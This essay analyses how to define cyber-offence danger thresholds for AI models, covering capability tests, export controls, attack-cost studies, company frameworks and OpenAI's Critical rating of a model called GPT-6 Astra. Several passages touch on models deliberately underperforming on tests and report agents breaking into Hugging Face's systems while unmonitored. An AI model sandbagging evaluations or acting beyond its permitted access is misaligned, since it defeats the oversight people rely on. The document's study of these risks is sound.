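Drink-driving law shows how a numerical limit can help enforcement. Before 1967, British prosecutors had to prove that drink had impaired a driver's ability to drive, which left room for argument about how the driver had walked or talked. Parliament then set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Some people drive badly below the limit, and a few probably drive safely above it, but the police can measure a driver's blood alcohol, and drivers can know the limit before they drive.

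This kind of advance notice also matters for AI companies, which decide on a training run months before they know what the model can do. They need to know which test result would oblige them to delay a release. Courts are also reluctant to punish people for breaking a rule they couldn't have understood beforehand. A stated level of performance on a stated kind of task would therefore be a better basis for a fine than a vague phrase like "advanced offensive capability."

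A testable definition also makes it easier to treat competitors alike. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. That would be hard to confirm without a measure that works on both companies' models. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made a similar argument about AI in general, proposing shared capability thresholds so that companies that take more care don't lose out. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

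Perplexity has weaknesses as a legal standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values that OpenAI published also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and a regulator would need a test it could run itself.

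Testable definitions also let a company commit to a threshold in advance. Once a model exists, the company can see what a delay would cost, and its staff have an incentive to find the evidence ambiguous. A threshold set beforehand limits how far they can reinterpret that evidence. OpenAI sets its indicator scores, which its framework calls "indicative thresholds", in advance, so they can serve this purpose. They restrain the company much less if outsiders don't know what they are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 text, criticizes the framework for containing almost nothing about the tests themselves.

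Finally, a regulator has to be able to defend its finding, because a company facing a fine will hire experts to dispute it. A court has to decide whom to believe if the finding depends on the impression of a few officials, but when it depends on a test, both sides can rerun the test and argue about specific things, such as whether the software around the model was good enough.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, reflects much of this reasoning. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk in terms of model capabilities. They may also add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

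The Code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model could do this by making attacks easier for less skilled people or by increasing the scale of attacks. The Code's examples cover automatically finding flaws and writing exploits, as well as operational use and scaling attacks. This description covers more than a CTF can score, although it doesn't mention stealth.

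Under its framework, OpenAI asks whether a danger is measurable before deciding to track it. The Code instead starts with four dangers that every signatory must address: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories must define measurable tiers for all four and can't leave one out for lack of a test. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

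OpenAI has had to work with both approaches. In 2025, it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. A year later, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which covers harmful manipulation and explains how the company meets the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. The Code's order seems better because it keeps the benefits of a testable line and makes the company responsible for finding a test.

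### The export control on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to define a cyber hazard partly by its ability to avoid detection. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on export controls for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013, its members added controls related to "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

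Under the definition, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

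Security researchers objected that this described their own work. Modern operating systems all have protective countermeasures, so almost any working exploit has to defeat them, even one a researcher writes to convince a software company that a flaw is serious. Professional testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, use tools that avoid detection because real attackers do. Researchers also feared that they would need an export licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in 2015, Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

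The United States shelved the draft and went back to the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to cyber incidents, and they narrowed the wording about software that operates intrusion tools. The United States published its own rule in 2021, eight years after the original decision.

This somewhat strengthens the case for testable definitions. Attackers and defenders often use the same techniques, so the amendments had to distinguish between them partly by purpose, and no technical test of software can show why someone sent it. A threshold for AI models based on stealth would have the same problem, since a model that can help a hired tester avoid detection can do the same for a criminal.

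But the case doesn't clearly favour testability. The part of the definition that caught ordinary exploit research was easy to test, since a laboratory can check whether software defeats an operating system's countermeasures. Its problem was that it covered too much. Breadth does less harm in a capability threshold, which obliges a developer to add safeguards but doesn't make every researcher apply for a licence. OpenAI, for example, could require identity checks for its riskier cyber functions and still let defenders use them.

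### How much a failed test can rule out

Clearing a model because it failed a test, as OpenAI has done, makes sense if dangerous models rarely fail, even if many safe ones pass. (Passing is the worrying result here, because it means that the model solved the tasks.)

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The developer has a test that 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe models pass. These figures are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, of which 190 would pass and 10 would fail. Of the 800 safe models, 320 would pass and 480 would fail.

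The developer can now work out what each result means:

- chance that a model is dangerous after a fail = 10 / (10 + 480), or about 2%
- chance that a model is dangerous after a pass = 190 / (190 + 320), or about 37%

A fail reduces the estimated probability that a model is dangerous tenfold. A pass nearly doubles it, but the model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. OpenAI says it wants tests with high precision and high recall. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, here 95%. Precision is the share of caught models that are dangerous, here only 37%. Ruling out danger depends mainly on recall, as the second row of this table shows. All three rows start from the same 20% estimate.

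| Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2% | 37% |
| 70% | 40% | 11% | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the second row, the test misses more of the dangerous models, so a fail is no longer very reassuring. This could happen if the testers don't bring out the model's full ability, or if the developer requires a model to pass several tests before treating it as dangerous. OpenAI did the latter with GPT-5.3-Codex, and a model that is dangerous only for its exploits might fail one of the tests. In the third row, the test has become so easy that nearly every model passes, and a pass hardly changes the estimate.

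To avoid missing dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings and the best supporting software. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it isn't High or Critical and recommend nothing further.

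If the model passes, the group can declare that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. Suppose that 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones pass the deep dive, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the first test. Then 171 of the 190 dangerous models would pass again, along with 32 of the 320 safe ones. A model that passed both tests would have a 171 / 203, or about 84%, chance of being dangerous.

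OpenAI roughly followed this pattern with Astra, and the expert assessments described in its *Path to Astra* (2026) served as the deep dive. OpenAI's framework also calls for "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, so the decision doesn't rest on scores alone.

### Dangers without a test

The main objection to a measurable criterion is that attackers aren't limited to what can be measured. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided when OpenAI published the 2025 framework, with some praising its clearer risk categories. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk.

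Nuclear weapons illustrate the problem. OpenAI moved them to the Research Categories partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Those barriers are a reason to worry less, but secrecy only makes the danger harder to assess, and would do so even if the danger were high.

OpenAI can answer that a Research Category is a commitment to build the missing tests. To address long-range autonomy, OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims, for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category. This covers a strong hacking model even if nobody has measured its autonomy. It may not cover a model that is good at running long operations but weak at exploits, because such a model may never reach High.

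British drink-driving law suggests a better answer. Parliament kept the older offence of driving while unfit when it introduced the alcohol limit, so the police can still prosecute a driver who is below the limit but plainly impaired. A company could likewise use a measurable threshold for most decisions and a broader definition for cases that the tests miss. Someone would have to apply the broader definition without a score, so decisions would be somewhat less predictable, but only in those cases.

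### Training towards the test

AI developers could train models narrowly for the test, much as a school judged by exam results may teach only what is in the exam, but their incentives are mixed. A high cyber score may help sell a model to security teams, but it also brings the model closer to a threshold that would delay its release. Training that raises the score without adding real ability would cause a false alarm, which wastes effort but is fairly safe. It would be dangerous to train a model to fail the test while leaving the ability in place.

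Testing a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI does, removes the simplest way for tests to understate a model's ability. Tests that outside companies keep private make it harder to train against specific tasks. Neither measure would reliably catch a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI responds to that problem by assuming the worst that the evidence allows, but only if it suspects the problem. The risk of manipulation is therefore a better reason to keep tests away from developers than to give up testable definitions. Companies could manipulate expert reviews too, and outsiders would find that harder to detect.

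### How quickly a line ages

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a capability considered advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to amend one definition, which is a very long time in AI.

A company can limit this problem by keeping the threshold separate from the tests. OpenAI wrote its Critical cyber threshold in April 2025 and was still applying it in September 2026. When it stopped trusting Astra's score on ExploitBench in between, it changed the test and kept the definition. The net-new criterion's fixed 2021 baseline also helps, because the comparison doesn't shift as each generation of AI tools becomes commonplace.

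OpenAI's stated reasons for revising the framework in August were mostly about safeguards. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, the company wanted stronger monitoring and containment while it was still training and testing its models. But according to Constantin, Pachocki said the model had not been monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Constantin doesn't connect this mistake to a particular test score. Still, it shows that when a company uses estimates of ability to decide which models to monitor, an underestimate can leave a capable model unmonitored.

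## The case for defining the hazard by how attacks are carried out

A developer can measure a model's abilities correctly and still misjudge the danger, because the danger also depends on who would use those abilities and for what. Some researchers therefore start from real attacks. Before choosing tests, they look at how attackers work, which parts of an attack take the most resources, and how much a model would change that.

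### Hazard, frequency and consequence

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues for defining the hazard by how attacks are carried out. It uses a standard division of risk assessment into three parts: hazard identification (what could go wrong), frequency analysis (how often it will happen), and consequence analysis (how much harm it will do). The paper points out that a benchmark covers the first part and only part of the second. Its designers identify a hazard when they choose which skill to test. The score indicates how reliably a model has that skill, which is one of several things that affect how often attackers would use it, but it doesn't measure how much harm they would do.

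They add seven factors to fill the gap. Cost, scale, access and evasion affect how often attackers would use a capability. The attackers' profile, novelty and the size of the attacker base affect how much harm they would do with it. The main example is phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files.

| Factor | What raises the risk | Phishing emails written by AI |
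|---|---|---|
| Cost | AI makes an existing operation much cheaper | Cheaper to write |
| Scale | Attackers can pursue many victims at once | Yes |
| Access | People with little skill can use the tool | Yes |
| Evasion | Attackers get past defences at least as easily as before | Possibly, because the writing is more fluent |
| Attacker profile | Capable attackers who want to do great harm adopt the tool | Mixed, from opportunists to states |
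| Novelty | AI makes a new kind of attack feasible | No, people already write these emails |
| Attacker base | People without expertise can run attacks that used to need it | Hardly, because the rest of the operation still takes infrastructure and skill |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda found little sign that criminals had taken up AI-written phishing quickly, although the first four rows imply that they should have. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, counted gradually more attacks until March 2023, when the number fell suddenly. It attributed the fall to the closure of Freenom, which gave away domain names. Access to domain names may have limited phishers more than the quality of their writing did.

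Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are measures the wrong skill.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. A count of attacks also wouldn't show whether each email fooled more people.

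Their other precedent is a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier misreads them. The paper that started the field has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them on this topic. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical version of the technique to cause harm in a working system. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera usually did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

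### A test of chat assistants

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then assessed one kind of misuse from start to finish, in which an attacker asks a chat assistant for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 prompts based on techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, each with one version that stated the malicious intent and another that asked a neutral question, as a system administrator might. They graded the answers to the neutral version automatically, by looking for expected text or by running the model's script in a sandbox, and ran the whole test five times.

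For comparison, they also gave the models 40 blunt requests from HarmBench, an existing set of harmful prompts.

| Model | Answered HarmBench requests | Answered requests with stated intent | Answered neutral prompts | Neutral prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

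The models rarely refused neutral questions, and it is hard to see how they could, since people with honest jobs ask many of the same ones. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although these figures alone might suggest a serious hazard. In their view, the assistants helped attackers work and learn a little faster but didn't make attacks much cheaper or let attackers run many more of them. A complete novice still couldn't carry out a whole attack, and the techniques were old.

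The case study shows that the same scores are compatible with quite different levels of risk. It supports the moderate rating less strongly, because Lukošiūtė and Swanda reached that rating by reasoning and did not measure how much time attackers saved or how many used assistants.

The test is also limited to what was easy to test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda picked techniques for which they could write a detailed prompt and grade the answer automatically, so no prompt covered getting into a network, moving between machines or preparing the accounts and servers for an attack.

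### Google DeepMind's attack chains

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to connect tests to attackers' costs. The Google DeepMind team started with over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts. These include the use of Gemini by state-backed groups from more than 20 countries. An entry may be only research on a published flaw or a request for help with a script, so the catalogue is not a record of 12,000 attacks. The team added detailed reconstructions of breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

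From these sources the team chose seven typical attack chains, favouring attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website with traffic
- interception of traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in web pages that other people visit

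Rodriguez and colleagues compare the set of attacks to the basket of goods used to measure inflation, because they want to track how the price of the same attacks changes as AI improves.

The next step is to find each chain's bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest, and design tests for them. The team proposes four measures of how much a model reduces the effort a stage requires: the time the model takes compared with a person or an existing tool, its success rate, the expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task across many targets. Together these would produce a "cost differential score" for the model.

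A solve rate can't serve as that score, because attackers also pay for the model's failures. Suppose a stage takes h hours by hand, and an attempt with the model takes a hours and succeeds with probability p. An attacker who tries the model once and does the work by hand if it fails will spend a + (1 − p)h hours on average. The saving, as a share of h, is

p − a/h

If a stage of an attack takes 40 hours by hand and a model's attempt takes 4, a model that succeeds 40% of the time saves 30% of the work on average. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt only wastes time, which isn't true inside a guarded network.

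Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private CTFs from the company now called Irregular, grouped by the bottleneck each concerned, and found it better at staying hidden than at exploitation. They presented the potential savings as a heatmap of attack types and stages, without giving a numerical score. They chose the puzzles based on evidence about attacks, but still relied on puzzles to measure the model and on judgment to estimate savings from the results.

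### What a cheaper stage is worth

A developer who tests a model only on exploitation could miss a larger saving for attackers elsewhere in the operation. Suppose a gang spends 10 hours on reconnaissance, 40 hours finding and exploiting flaws, and 50 hours setting up covert infrastructure and keeping access. If a model cuts the work of exploitation by 90%, the gang saves 36 hours, or 36% of the total. If it cuts the work of infrastructure and access by 90%, the gang saves 45 hours, or 45%.

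The saving is the stage's share of the total cost multiplied by the percentage reduction in that stage's cost. Even a model that did all the exploitation instantly would save this gang only 40% of its total cost.

But the shares change if the gang attacks several targets. In the second row of this table, the gang spends 40 of the 50 hours on infrastructure that serves five targets and the other 10 on keeping access to each one. In the third row, each target has its own infrastructure, but one exploit works on all five.

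| Case | Hours per target | Saved by cutting exploitation 90% | Saved by cutting infrastructure and access 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 100 | 36% | 45% |
| Infrastructure shared by five targets | 68 | 53% | 24% |
| Exploit shared by five targets | 68 | 11% | 66% |

These hours are invented, so the example can't show which stage actually takes the longest. Rodriguez and colleagues collected some real estimates by asking ten offensive-security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts assumed a Google specialist of median skill working without AI. The stages come from the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-part model of an attack.

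| Stage | Average share of cost | Saved by cutting the stage 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malicious tool) | 36% | 32% |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 17% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data or causing damage) | 18% | 16% |
| Exploitation (triggering the flaw on the target) | 10% | 9% |
| Delivery | 8% | 7% |
| Command and control | 6% | 6% |
| Installation (establishing lasting access) | 3% | 3% |

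Reconnaissance cost about twice as much as exploitation, which supports the complaint that CTFs skip an expensive part of the job by supplying the target. But installation and command-and-control together made up less than 10% of the total cost, far below the 50% in the invented example.

The survey doesn't settle whether exploits or tradecraft take more effort, because the stages mix the two. Building the malicious tool can include writing an exploit, which CTFs test, and making malware hard to detect, which they mostly don't. Lockheed Martin's model also has no separate stage for staying hidden. The experts estimated the effort for a Google specialist, who could complete every stage given enough time. For a gang with nobody able to write an exploit, that stage is nearly impossible, so an AI model that supplied one would enable attacks the gang probably couldn't carry out otherwise.

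Lukošiūtė and Swanda also recommend measuring costs. They cite a 2024 analysis by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which found that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do. They want researchers to compare models with the tools attackers already have and, before building a test for a capability, to consider whether attackers would adopt it.

### OpenAI's threat model for campaigns

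OpenAI came close to this view in February 2026, when it chose whole campaigns over single actions as the unit for assessing cyber risk in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. It based that choice on a threat model, for which it profiled likely attackers, traced how they could cause severe harm and identified the steps where its technology could make a difference. OpenAI expects AI to remove limits on people, time or money in planning, carrying out or sustaining these campaigns. This fits its definition of High, which already refers to bottlenecks.

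OpenAI distinguishes such campaigns from conventional abuse, meaning opportunistic and fairly simple crime such as phishing, basic malware and some ransomware. Lukošiūtė and Swanda do not make this distinction, and in their framework a tool that made ordinary crime much cheaper would count as a larger risk.

The threat model appears in the part of the card about safeguards. OpenAI used it to sort users' requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, and to decide which accounts its staff should review. Each category describes a single request, but OpenAI also tracks the risk from each account over time, which is the closest it comes to assessing a campaign. OpenAI still based its decision to treat the model as High on three benchmarks. A company can watch a series of requests only after people start using a model, so it is easier to assess campaigns when monitoring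 users than when evaluating a model before release.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, flaws, techniques, stages and impact, and to look for bottlenecks where AI would provide meaningful uplift.

### Objections

Defenders of capability tests can reply that the tests were meant only to identify a hazard. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, defines its subject by the offensive tasks that a model can perform, and explicitly does not estimate real-world risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda do not object to this, but they ask researchers either to assess the risk properly or to say that they have not, because policymakers cite test scores in discussions of risk whatever the researchers intended.

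A stronger version of the objection is that nobody can predict which capabilities will become threatening, so developers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that their framework probably leaves out important factors, but reply that researchers still have to decide where to spend their effort, especially on defences. This reply justifies narrowing defensive work better than it justifies narrowing tests, because failing to test a skill that attackers use could be very harmful, while testing one they never use only wastes some work.

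Another objection is that data on attackers arrive late. For their 2025 paper, Lukošiūtė and Swanda had to judge the effect of ChatGPT on phishing from figures for 2022 to 2024. The data are also hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow a trend to be confidently attributed to AI rather than to something unrelated. The survey of Google's experts partly avoids this problem, because estimating what an attack cost before AI doesn't require data about AI. The survey can show where savings would matter, but not whether attackers are making them.

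The hardest objection to answer is that a definition based on operations is difficult to apply before anyone has been harmed. A developer can't lawfully attack real companies to test how well its model runs a campaign. Simulations are a partial substitute. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls tests of single tasks very useful but insufficient to capture real attacks, and its *CyScenarioBench* introduced scenarios meant to have the uncertainty and dependencies of a real campaign. GPT-5.3-Codex failed those scenarios.

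Others are trying to estimate the risk directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, combines experts' estimates of separate risk factors into a total. But a developer would still have to decide how much to trust such a total.

Rodriguez and colleagues' method is the most practical response so far. It uses evidence about past attacks to determine which skills matter, and developers test models for those skills before release. The tests will lag behind if AI leads attackers to adopt quite different methods.

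### How the argument has fared

The moderate rating of 2025 applied to chat assistants. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that releasing open-source tools to automate the later stages of ransomware attacks would raise the risk considerably, because such tools would save labour and let attackers scale up. Attackers had something similar by late 2026.

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent frameworks that security testers had developed to probe their clients' systems, and running them on cheap open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC found that these frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and were cheap to run at scale.

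The cost, scale and access factors therefore held up well. The judgment on novelty did too, since the NCSC said none of the weaknesses being exploited were new. The frameworks are currently worse at evasion than a careful human because they are noisy and easy to detect.

The number of attackers is harder to judge. The NCSC said that a typical attacker could already get everything these agents' tools offer. But the security company Check Point says the expertise barrier between capable attackers and the rest is disappearing, according to Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026). Check Point has an interest in saying so because it sells defences against such attacks.

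NDTV Profit's *AI Is Making Cyberattacks More Autonomous And Dangerous* (2026) describes an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled account holders used about 16 attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The narrow gap suggests that AI is making up for missing skill, though the number of techniques doesn't measure success, and the sample includes only people Anthropic caught.

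Overall attack counts are less informative. The security company CrowdStrike found 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*. The count could have risen simply because more groups had started using AI, even if AI made no difference to their attacks.

The NCSC's account counts against defining the hazard mainly by hard exploits or stealth. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attack frameworks mostly go after default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak connections between programs. A model doesn't need to solve professional CTFs to do that, and evidently doesn't need to hide well. OpenAI's threat model would leave out many of these attacks as opportunistic crime,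 however numerous they became. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework would include them, because cheaper attacks can add up to more harm even if each one does no more damage than before.

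## The case that finding and exploiting flaws is hazard enough

Attackers who get in with leaked passwords don't need a model that discovers new flaws, but those attempting the worst attacks may. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write working exploits for them could be a severe hazard even if it is poor at hiding, keeping access or choosing targets. Most large developers' thresholds allow for this view, and one company's threshold covers only the ability to find and exploit such flaws.

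### What six companies' thresholds cover

The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. Companies revise these thresholds, so some of the rows below may be out of date.

| Company | Threshold in brief | Exploitation | End-to-end automation | Stealth | Target planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate exploiting them | Yes | No | No | No |
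| Anthropic | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | No | No | No | No |
| Meta | Automates the compromise of a well-protected corporate network, exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or enables fraud on a very large scale | Yes | Yes | No | No |
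| Microsoft | Helps less skilled people mount destructive attacks or exploit major flaws, or helps experts use novel strategies against hardened targets | Yes | No | No | Only at Medium |
| OpenAI | Automates either exploitation or whole operations, at two levels of difficulty | Yes | Yes | No | Implied at Critical |

Five of the six companies mention exploiting flaws, and the Forum reports that nearly all of them treat discovering zero-days as a major marker. Amazon comes closest to defining the hazard as exploitation alone. Google DeepMind names no skill, so its evaluators have to decide which skills add harm.

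Only Anthropic mentions stealth. It gives "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" as one of three examples, alongside chains of zero-day exploits and complex malware. The examples are alternatives, so a model that found the zero-days could meet the threshold even if it left obvious traces. Microsoft mentions identifying targets, but only at its Medium level, where the model helps unskilled people with simple phishing and impersonation.

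OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a High model as one that could either develop working remote exploits for zero-days in well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with "complex, stealthy" intrusions into companies and industrial sites. Besides including the word "stealthy", this description is stricter than the Preparedness Framework about exploits, because the framework requires only flaws that are useful in operations, even if they are already known or can't be exploited remotely. It is looser about intrusions, because a model that only assists would qualify, while the framework refers to automating the operation.

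OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three cyber tiers. Tier 2 resembles High, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Their examples include long-running stealthy campaigns, avoiding discovery and campaigns that the model directs itself. But the lowest tier, Tier 1, covers advice on operational security, meaning how to keep an attack from revealing who is behind it, even when that advice helps a campaign last longer. OpenAI seems to regard stealth as a severe danger only when the model can do the hiding itself.

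### The "or" in OpenAI's definitions

A model can reach OpenAI's High or Critical level by either an exploit route or an operations route. OpenAI can therefore rate a model Critical without evidence about how well the model runs an operation.

| Exploits | Whole operations | Rating with "or" | Rating if OpenAI had written "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can do this | Nobody has tested this | Critical | Undecided |
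| Model can't do this | Nobody has tested this | Undecided | Not Critical |
| Model can't do this | Model can do this | Critical | Not Critical |
| Model can't do this | Model can't do this | Not Critical | Not Critical |

Because of the "or" in OpenAI's Critical threshold, a high exploit score can justify safeguards on its own. A low score can't rule out that a model meets the threshold, because the model might still run operations by some other means. Attackers get into well-patched networks with stolen passwords, for example, or through a supplier that the victim trusts. OpenAI could argue that nobody can attack a hardened target without good exploits, so a model that fails the exploit tests must also fail on operations, but that is plausible only for some targets.

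A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" either route, so other routes could also count. For Critical, only those two routes count. A model that only helped skilled people hide far better could therefore be High on a generous reading, but not Critical.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 1, 2026 announcement that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold began with the model's perfect score on ExploitBench. Each of the 41 tasks gives the model a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixed it. According to OpenAI's system card, the grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that achieves the last one gets full marks for the task.

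The model has five attempts at each flaw and needs to succeed only once. If it had the same chance p of success on every attempt, its chance of a perfect score would be

(1 − (1 − p)^5)^41

With p at 56%, this comes to about one half. A score of 100% is therefore compatible with failing on many individual attempts.

OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the published flaws, so it also tested the model on 20 newer, high-severity ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on the newer set, against 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security vendor Penligent gives the same figures and attributes them to OpenAI's launch materials. The fall from 100% fits OpenAI's suspicion, but it doesn't show how much Astra remembered, because the newer flaws may be harder. OpenAI also describes these results as rates of running arbitrary code, which may exclude the partial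 credit that ExploitBench gives.

The test also gave better evidence that Astra can do more than remember. While working on the 20 known flaws, it found two zero-days and used them in a chain of exploits. Nobody had published an account of the zero-days for it to learn from.

OpenAI's experts then set Astra to work on a widely used browser and on the kernel, or core, of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code, standard tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

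In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the released browser, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the released one, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

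This evidence supports the exploit route. All six automated benchmarks in the system card concern finding flaws, exploiting them or working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's plain-language summary of why Astra is Critical also describes finding unknown flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems, and doesn't mention running an operation. The card's main evidence on longer attacks comes from Irregular, whose multi-stage scenarios Astra mostly solved, but OpenAI does not say that it relied on the operations route.

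Even for exploits, the published evidence is narrower than the definition, which requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems. OpenAI describes full attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests add zero-days in mobile phones and cloud databases, though its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular evidently mean different things by "hardened". It is also unclear whether a few products count as "many systems", because a single kernel can run on millions of servers, phones and factory machines.

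OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. It released the model to a small group of vetted customers in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. If that is right, many exploits now exist for at least one critical product.

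### Why exploits might be enough

OpenAI argues in its Preparedness Framework that if one person or group could exploit any software from start to finish, they could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself. Irregular similarly concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because the model consistently found and exploited high-impact flaws. It reached this conclusion even though Astra's evasion score was 52%, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%.

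Worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, are the clearest case. An exploit that could drive a worm through a widely used system is one of OpenAI's three catastrophe scenarios for Astra. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Every machine it locked showed a ransom demand, so the attack was not hidden, but it still did great damage because it spread faster than most victims could respond.

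The attackers behind WannaCry were not especially good at the other parts of the attack. They collected little ransom, and a security researcher largely stopped the worm by registering a web address that it checked before running. Better planning would have made WannaCry worse, but the exploit was enough to make it a disaster.

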